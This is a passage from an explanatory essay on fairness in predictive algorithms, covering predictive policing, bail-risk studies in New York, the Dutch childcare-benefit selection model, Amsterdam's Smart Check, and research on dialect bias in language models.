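When the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls. At first, B gets an average of 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4%. Once B has 52.4% of the balls in the urn, the officer goes there more often, and B's share of new balls rises to 54.8%. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of the balls already in the urn, so in the long run the officer goes only to B, even though a fair division would be close to half and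 half.

The model assumes that an officer records crime at its true rate in either district, so the feedback loop can start without any prejudice on the officer's part. Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because they enter the records from both districts wherever the officer is, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with drug-use estimates for two Oakland districts with many recorded crimes. Based on those estimates, one district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the model used only crimes that officers found themselves.

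The remedy is to throw away some of the data. If police go to district A on nine days out of ten and both districts have the same crime rate, they will find nine crimes in A for every one in B. Dropping 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B makes the two equal. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data this way in simulations, its patrols fluctuated around the right shares. The correction works only if officers record crime and residents report it at its true rate, so it may fail if people in one district have stopped calling the police.

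### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Ensign and colleagues suspect that re-arrest scores have a similar problem, because only released defendants can commit new crimes outside jail. This is the selective labels problem that the bank had with the applicants it refused. It also makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would do better than a judge, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released.

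In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) attempted the comparison with the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict failure to appear. This label depends less on policing than re-arrest does, because the court notices when a defendant is missing, but the data still included only people the police had arrested.

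The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges might have known the risk and accepted it, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. New York cases go largely to whichever judge is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 out of another 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record. They treat the ten with the highest predicted risk as jailed, count the missed court dates among the remaining 80, and compare that count with the one for the strict judge's 80. They don't have to guess how anyone would have behaved if released, because they only use the model to choose among people the lenient judge let go.

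In the real data, the stricter judges' jailing rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, and they had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Jailing people in order of predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction with the same number of people jailed. The strict judges had jailed many people with low predicted risk.

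The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model makes every release decision. If the model released as many people as the judges did, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. It could instead jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Because the model would release some people whom the judges had jailed, the researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved. They assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

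That assumption could make the model look better than it is. If a judge jailed a man because his sister told the court he had bought a plane ticket, released men with similar records are a poor guide to what that man would have done if released. The researchers found broadly similar results even when they assumed that judges knew a lot that wasn't in the records, and the comparison of strict and lenient judges supports the same conclusion. The exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that judges often misjudge which defendants are risky.

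A different test suggests why. The researchers trained another model to predict what a typical judge would decide from a defendant's record, then used its predictions to choose the order in which to release people. This worked much better than the judges' own decisions. Whatever else the judges reacted to beyond the record, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average. This is the best support in the dispute for the defender who values consistency, because the consistent rule was also more accurate.

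In the simulations, a suitable version of the rule could reduce failures to appear, the number of people in jail and racial disparities at the same time. A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties, where the model predicted either flight or re-arrest, also found large gains. But predicting re-arrest brings back the problem that the data depend on what the police record.

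As with the health-care score, the results depended on what the model was trained to predict. Training it to predict failure to appear also reduced violent crime, but training it to predict violent crime reduced it further, and could have cut murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% without jailing more people. The model's predictions could not determine whether to aim for fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail. That choice depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned to court, compared with releasing someone who would not. Philosophers discuss this weighing of errors under the name inductive risk.

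### Scores in use

The New York figures describe what would happen if judges followed the model, but real judges can ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) notes that people who use such tools often override them, and that it has been unclear whether they do so because they have information the algorithm lacks or because they are biased. Selective labels are a problem here too, because when a judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, no one can find out whether the recommendation was right.

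Audits for racial bias face the same difficulty. To calculate a false positive rate for everyone who comes before a court, an auditor would have to know how many jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed statistical methods for measuring discrimination by bail algorithms despite this missing information.

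Recommendations can also change decisions for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to judges' concern for their reputations. If a released defendant is later arrested for a violent crime, the judge can point to the algorithm's recommendation. Officials who decide which scores lead to a lenient recommendation may therefore affect how many people are released before trial, even if the scores stay the same.

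## Opaque and transparent scores: welfare checks in the Netherlands

ProPublica could test COMPAS because it obtained the scores through a public records request. Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit had no similar access to the scores that singled some of them out. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, used a machine-learned model to choose which claims its staff would check by hand. During those years, Toeslagen wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros, which became a national scandal. What happened to parents after the model selected their claims depended on a much wider policy, and the official inquiries make it possible to distinguish the model's role from the policy's fairly well.

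### How the model chose claims

About 583,000 households receive the benefit, which covers part of the cost of formal childcare. Toeslagen pays it in advance and corrects the amount later, so a false claim can bring in money before anyone checks it. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), political pressure to fight fraud was already growing when a criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

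Toeslagen's staff built the model in 2013. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how it worked. The staff gave the model thousands of claims that caseworkers had already found correct or incorrect, along with indicators such as income, debts, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. If incorrect claims more often involved childcare over ten kilometres away, for example, a longer distance raised the score. Every month the model gave each new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than nine in ten claims scored below 0.2. Caseworkers received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to check. An employee told the regulator that this meant the top 100, but the model selected about 26,000 childcare claims in all, or more than 300 a month.

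One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The staff included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, foreign claimants made more mistakes. A "no" raised the score, but never enough by itself to get a claim selected. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. As the model received more correct claims from foreigners over the years, it gave the indicator less weight. In October 2018 Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. A defender of machine learning could fairly say that the data corrected a suspicion people had put into the model, but the correction took five years, and in the meantime the indicator raised the scores of claimants without Dutch nationality.

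The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which none of the indicators recorded. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data.

After the nationality indicator was removed, the model still had an indicator linked to nationality, which measured how long a claimant had held a Dutch citizen service number. According to the model's documentation, its purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the country. The ministry drew parliament's attention to the link with nationality only in April 2022 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

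The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, measured the combined effect of all the indicators in its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, using data on all 527,838 people who received childcare benefit in 2014. The model selected 0.33% of those of Dutch origin and 2.69% of those of foreign origin, a group that included people with a foreign or second nationality and people who had immigrated since 1989. It also selected 1.43% of dual nationals, compared with 0.43% of everyone else. The nationality indicator can't account for that difference, because it treated dual nationals as Dutch.

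These percentages do not show whether the selected claims contained more mistakes. The institute found similar gaps among parents who used the same type of childcare or had the same number of children, but it did not adjust for income or family situation. Both probably matter, since the highest benefits go to people on low incomes. In *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the selected childcare claimants had a partner, compared with 86% of all claimants. The institute concluded only that the gaps justified a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would have to rebut in each case.

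### What caseworkers and parents could see

Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. This may have stopped some from treating a high score as evidence of guilt, but it also meant they could not simply ask a mother why her childminder lived so far away. Instead, they compared the whole claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. New claimants sometimes waited months for their first payment.

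The decisions parents received did not mention how the check had started. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* adds that parents who managed to see their files usually could not find the reason there either, and that courts looked mainly at the written grounds for a decision. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that nationality played no part in selecting claimants for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the director of Toeslagen admitted that this answer had been incomplete. Amnesty International called the result a "black hole of accountability".

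The secrecy made mistakes in the labels harder to find. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that Toeslagen wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly. Claims that caseworkers had checked then became new training examples, so if the office lost a letter, a correct claim could enter the training data labelled as incorrect. Toeslagen also trained the model on some randomly selected claims, which reduces the selective labels problem found in bail records, but those claims could be mislabelled too.

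In 2021 Toeslagen tested a different method on 500 rent benefit claims, using fixed signs of confusion, such as a claimant changing the rent three times in quick succession. The caseworker knew which sign had led to the check and told the claimant.

### The harm done by the wider policy

Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the rules so strictly that a caseworker could stop a childcare benefit and demand the money back because some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. This was true whether or not the model had prompted the check.

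An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined whether people selected by the model fared worse than others. Toeslagen employees went through 1,200 files selected by the model and 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors reviewed the method. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. For childcare benefit, the comparison group consisted of claims that Toeslagen had picked because the benefit was large.

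| Childcare claims | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No complete reply to a request for documents | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Reminder sent after an incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Entry in the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Flag for manual checks of all later changes | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The law required Toeslagen to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, but most people in both groups never got one. The study found no sign that caseworkers treated people selected by the model more harshly, apart from flagging them more often for later checks. This is good evidence that the harshness came from the policy. But the study did not test whether the model selected the right people, so it doesn't show that the model was harmless. A check could ruin a family over a missing form, so a higher chance of being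 checked was itself a harm.

Between 60% and 70% of the model's selections ended with a lower benefit or none. This rate doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because a caseworker could stop a benefit over an unanswered letter.

Some of the worst damage came from an easily understood, consistently applied rule that involved no machine learning. Between 2012 and 2019, Toeslagen automatically attributed "intent or gross negligence" to anyone whose debt exceeded a set amount. About 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label, and a later sample suggested that it was unjustified in 94% of cases. People with the label could not get a payment plan based on their income and had to repay everything within 24 months.

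In 2014 the odds of selection by the fraud team that investigated childcare agencies were 16 times as high for people of foreign origin as for people of Dutch origin, compared with 8 times for the model. This comparison does not cleanly separate human decisions from the model's, because the Ministerie van Financiën found that Toeslagen had added the model's scores to the files of a screening team that helped decide which fraud investigations to open.

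Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for childcare or rent checks, about 5,500 were later officially recognised as victims of the scandal. That number is uncertain. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that, according to seven sources of the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases by the time of 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). In their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a November 2026 ruling that the state is liable for the harm that a victim's children suffered.

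### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

People often call a system like this a black box. *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why someone may be unable to see inside one. An organisation may keep the system secret. The code may be available to people who lack the expertise to read it. The model may also be so complex that even an expert with full access can't follow how it combines its thousands of learned numbers. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy. A lay reader still needs an expert to explain it, and the expert may need a simpler model to be able to follow how it works.

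The Dutch model was opaque mainly because it was secret. Its scorecards listed how much each indicator contributed, so a specialist could have added up a claimant's points. When parliament demanded the model in 2021, the state secretary replied that nobody could turn an IT application into readable documents at the push of a button. She sent more than seventy documents and offered a technical briefing, but most members of parliament lacked the expertise to understand the model. By then, its weights and thresholds had changed so often that nobody could reconstruct exactly why it had selected particular claims.

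The law can protect the secrecy of a score's formula. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin case on the use of COMPAS in sentencing, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in it. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge cited this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. The state's supreme court held that he could check the answers and the criminal record used to produce the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

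Checking the inputs lets a defendant correct a wrong date of birth, but not argue that the formula gives his age too much weight. The court required a written warning to judges that the weights were secret and that some studies had raised questions about the score's treatment of minorities. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the lawyers on both sides could give the court few answers about how COMPAS worked. Publishing the formula would not have solved this problem by itself, but it would have let the defence hire someone who could explain it.

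In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) used ProPublica's records from Broward County to test a defense companies sometimes give for opaque models, that their complexity makes them more accurate. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. COMPAS, which came with a 137-item questionnaire, was right about 65% of the time. Groups of people recruited online, who read a few lines about each defendant and decided by majority vote, also reached 67%. The errors made by the formula and the online groups fell unequally on Black and white defendants, much as those made by COMPAS did.

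Northpointe's successor, Equivant, replied that the risk score uses only six inputs and that the other questions concern a defendant's needs. If so, COMPAS was never very complex, and defendants couldn't understand it mainly because it was secret. The finding about human judgment is weaker. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that people did about as well as an algorithm when told after each answer whether they were right, but often did worse without this feedback, which judges rarely get. Neither objection affects the comparison between COMPAS and the formula with two variables. That result doesn't apply to every kind of data, though, since no formula with two variables could recognise a face or read a paragraph.

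### Whether a machine seems more neutral

If people overestimate how neutral machines are, they may object less to an unfair score than to an unfair official. Psychologists have tested this by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only whether a person or a machine made it.

Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, told participants about decisions that had left women or members of racial minorities worse off. Participants were less likely to call the outcome biased if they believed that an algorithm had produced it. They assumed that an algorithm ignores who a person is and applies its rules to everyone alike, and they inferred fairness from that consistency. Members of the disadvantaged groups did the same.

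*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring, including one with technology workers. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They also blamed the company less. They were right about the motive, but the company is still responsible for choosing a discriminatory program, and the rejected women are no better off.

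Another pair of experiments tested whether people follow a machine's advice, rather than whether they think it fair. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. In a later experiment, national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

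In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that participants who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a person. Participants could earn money by forecasting, among other things, how well business students would do, and could rely on the model or on a person. Human forecasts of the students had errors 15% to 29% larger than the model's. This seems to conflict with the result from Logg and colleagues, but they gave no feedback, so their participants never saw the algorithm fail. Both results make sense if people start with some confidence in a machine and lose it quickly when they see errors. Dutch parents and caseworkers had little chance to recognize errors as the model's, since nobody told them which claims it had selected.

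Three of these four studies compared a machine with a person, and the fourth varied whether people had seen the machine perform. None varied opacity, so they can't show that a secret or complex algorithm seems more neutral than an open one.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) varied transparency in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each one. Some saw the weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only its answer. Participants who saw the weights in the two-fact model were better at predicting its answers. But seeing the weights did not make people better at following the model when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers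 suspected that the extra detail overloaded participants. The experiments measured reliance on the model, not belief in its neutrality, so whether transparency affects that belief remains an open question.

People aren't transparent either, although they may seem so. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked participants how well they understood a decision process, had them try to explain it, and then asked again. Their confidence fell more when the decision maker was a person than when it was an algorithm, which suggests they had overestimated their understanding of people more.

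Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased advice affects decisions by having 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so we can't tell whether participants followed the AI because it seemed neutral or would have followed any adviser. Either way, an official who reviews each recommendation may correct less of its bias than those who require human review expect.

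### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a model with the opposite qualities to the tax authority's. Smart Check was meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a problem in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the news organisation requested the documents and code in January 2023, and Amsterdam complied at once. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

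The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each fact about an applicant and adds up the results, so a reader can see how much each fact raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 facts, on topics such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and ethnic background. It labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the public register of algorithms, says that one employee then checked the label, another carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision.

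The training cases were past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the model were trained on an evenly split sample and then applied to a population in which 7% of cases were worth investigating, its scores would be much too high. An applicant at the threshold of 0.56 would really have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, assuming that the 15 facts were related to the label in the same way in the sample and the population.

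The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch people to be flagged wrongly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. The caseworkers had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than others.

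Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the original model that make the city's choice of measure clear.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

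As with COMPAS, the measures give conflicting results. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that the same percentage of each group as a whole would be wrongly investigated. This aim is defensible, but it can still treat innocent people unequally. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 37% for an innocent non-Dutch applicant.

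### Reweighting the training cases

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. A model can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to people who resemble the non-Western applicants. Reweighting leaves the records unchanged but multiplies the loss on the 40 Western applicants with the label by 1.25 and on the other 60 by 0.83. For non-Western applicants, it multiplies the loss on the 60 with the label by 0.83 and on the other 40 by 1.25. Each group now counts as 50 applicants with the label and 50 without, so telling the groups apart no longer reduces the model's loss overall.

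Amsterdam shifted its weights in these directions. How such a change affects a model's accuracy depends on why the labels differed. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the change offsets some of their error. If the two groups really differed, the model will now underestimate one and overestimate the other. Nobody can tell from the training records which is true, so someone has to decide on other grounds.

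In the first test, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. But among the people it flagged, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often the flag was wrong grew considerably. The city had corrected only for nationality, and full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to get a wrong flag, were now at an even greater disadvantage.

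In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on live applications for about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the city's register dates it to April through July. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged wrongly than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find something was about the same as under the old process. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the pilot showed that the system was "still not fair and effective". In late November the city announced that it was abandoning the model.

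A threshold set too low could explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the earlier test, or the correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. The pilot also lasted only three months, so chance could have played a part. The city could not compare the model's judgment with its caseworkers' over the same months, because the model had entirely replaced their first screening.

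### What openness achieved

Amsterdam's openness made the model easier to test and stop. The city found the first bias before the model's flags had any consequences, and the second within months. The tax authority used its model for more than six years, and the Ministerie van Financiën concedes that nobody reflected properly on its overall results until late 2019. Secrecy can't fully explain the difference, since a public body can test a secret model. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

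Publication also let outsiders dispute the choice of fairness measure, which the code alone would not have justified. They still had to trust the city to some extent, because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports therefore designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, though the conclusions were much the same.

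The city could see how each of the 15 facts affected a score, but it couldn't learn from this whether the labels were right or how the next applicants would differ from earlier ones. To find that out, it needed people to investigate new cases.

Published information also needs updating. The Municipality of Amsterdam last changed its register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the system. The entry marks the system as out of use but omits the pilot's results, and it still lists among the model's advantages that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

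The dispute at the tax authority has moved on to its current systems. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses a report by the news site Follow the Money that the regulator considers more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms illegal. The tax authority calls this exaggerated, because the regulator only "questions" in its letter whether they comply with the law.

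## Dialect and language models: bias that training hides

Amsterdam's model used 15 facts about each applicant, so the city could leave out nationality. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works from whole texts. An employer who uses one to assess application letters can delete the names, but the wording may still show which community an applicant comes from.

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. Given a passage, often from the web, the model estimates the probability of every possible next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that follows, which is lowest when the estimates match the frequencies in the text. If "she" follows "The nurse said that" four times as often as "he", the best estimates make "she" four times as likely. The model learns grammar, geography and prejudice this way, much as image models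 learn associations from captions.

In post-training, people then compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers these raters prefer more likely. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* describes this training as effective against explicit hate speech and open stereotypes, but raters can only mark down bias they notice.

### One message in two dialects

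Linguists can find prejudices that people don't admit to by playing listeners two recordings of the same passage in different accents and asking what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this "matched guise" test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They compared Standard American English (SAE) with African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules. In AAE, for example, an unchanging "be" marks habitual actions or states.

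Matched-guise probing compares a language model's responses to the same message in African American English (AAE) and Standardized American English (SAE). One AAE tweet in the study begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence about a person who says it, without mentioning race, and record the probability that the model gives to a word like "lazy" as the next word. If this is 0.3% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the SAE version, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. They average these logarithms over 2,019 pairs of tweets and repeat the procedure with other unfinished sentences, because small changes in wording can affect the result. An average above zero means that the model associates the word more with AAE than with SAE.

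Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the results. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its five strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in the dialect, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

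The researchers conclude that the associations with dialect are more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in people, even in 1933. That comparison is weaker than the one between direct questions and dialect, because the people surveyed in 1933 chose the words they thought fitted best, whereas the probe ranks words by a ratio. A word can therefore rank first even if the model would rarely use it about anyone.

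The same method can test the decisions models make. The models associated AAE least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier or guard. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE. A tweet about bad dreams isn't evidence of a crime in either dialect, so both conviction rates are unjustified, but the gap between them comes from the defendant's dialect.

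Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors to see whether a general bias against nonstandard writing, unrelated to race, could explain such results. They found that neither a bias against dialects in general nor a bias against deviations from SAE adequately explained the associations. Texts with more features of AAE also produced stronger stereotypes.

### What human feedback changed

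The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, to see what effect the feedback has. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is far too large to be due to chance, but the small one in the second row could easily be. Making models larger did not help either. Larger models predicted AAE text better and expressed less prejudice when asked directly, but their associations with the dialect were more prejudiced.

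Hofmann and colleagues think developers removed the kind of racism they knew about. Engineers filter openly racist pages out of the training data, and raters penalize openly racist answers, but the usual collections of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and mainstream English equally. Post-training may even add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which reward models, the stand-ins for human raters during post-training, often preferred mainstream English to AAE.

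GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in more than human feedback. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that shared their initial training and differed only in post-training. In direct prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that "black" goes with a revolver and "white" with a wallet. In indirect prompts, they asked it to match the words itself. Post-training cut biased answers to the direct prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect prompts, where random matching would give 50%, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

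Sun and colleagues also found that, after post-training, a smaller version of Llama 3 internally represented "black" and "white" in the indirect prompts mainly as colours. They suspect that the prompts therefore never triggered its trained caution about race. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, biased answers fell to 38.5%. When they altered the smaller model's internal state so that it represented the two words as races, its biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

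This is good evidence that the caution depends on the model detecting that race is involved. It is less clear that the 91.4% measures prejudice against people, because English links the colour black with gloom and guilt, as in "black mood" and "blackmail", and a model that treats the word as a colour may be reproducing those links.

Post-training also does not always reduce the bias a model states openly. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of training on human feedback, found unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompts named the group.

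### Two tweets side by side

Employers usually compare applicants, whereas Hofmann and colleagues gave the models one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six pairs of opposites such as politeness and rudeness. The models rated the tweets separately in one test and side by side in another.

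When the models rated tweets separately, the SAE tweets scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Most gaps were small to moderate, from under 0.2 standard deviations for determination to between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation. When the models rated tweets side by side, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An audit that scores one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other.

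The researchers also tried telling the models which dialect each tweet was in. This made little consistent difference when the models rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side ratings it widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that models respond more favorably when race is explicit, although Kondapally and colleagues see a conflict. The labels identified a way of writing, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had asked about a group of people. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) also treat naming a dialect and using it as separate sources of bias. They found that models attributed more negative traits to writers of some German dialects than to writers of standard German.

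To reduce the bias, Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama further to give each AAE tweet the score it had already given the SAE version. When the model then rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The side-by-side results were unreliable. Telling a model to be fair often reduced the gaps, but the effect varied from run to run.

Both studies use the same tweets, so they share any fault in the translations. Paid crowd workers wrote the SAE versions, and if they wrote more carefully than people do on Twitter, some of the gap in "sophistication" reflects formality rather than dialect.

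### Names pass, dialect fails

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on new texts between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment changed only the name in a short biography, and the other changed the dialect of a text while keeping its content the same. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable.

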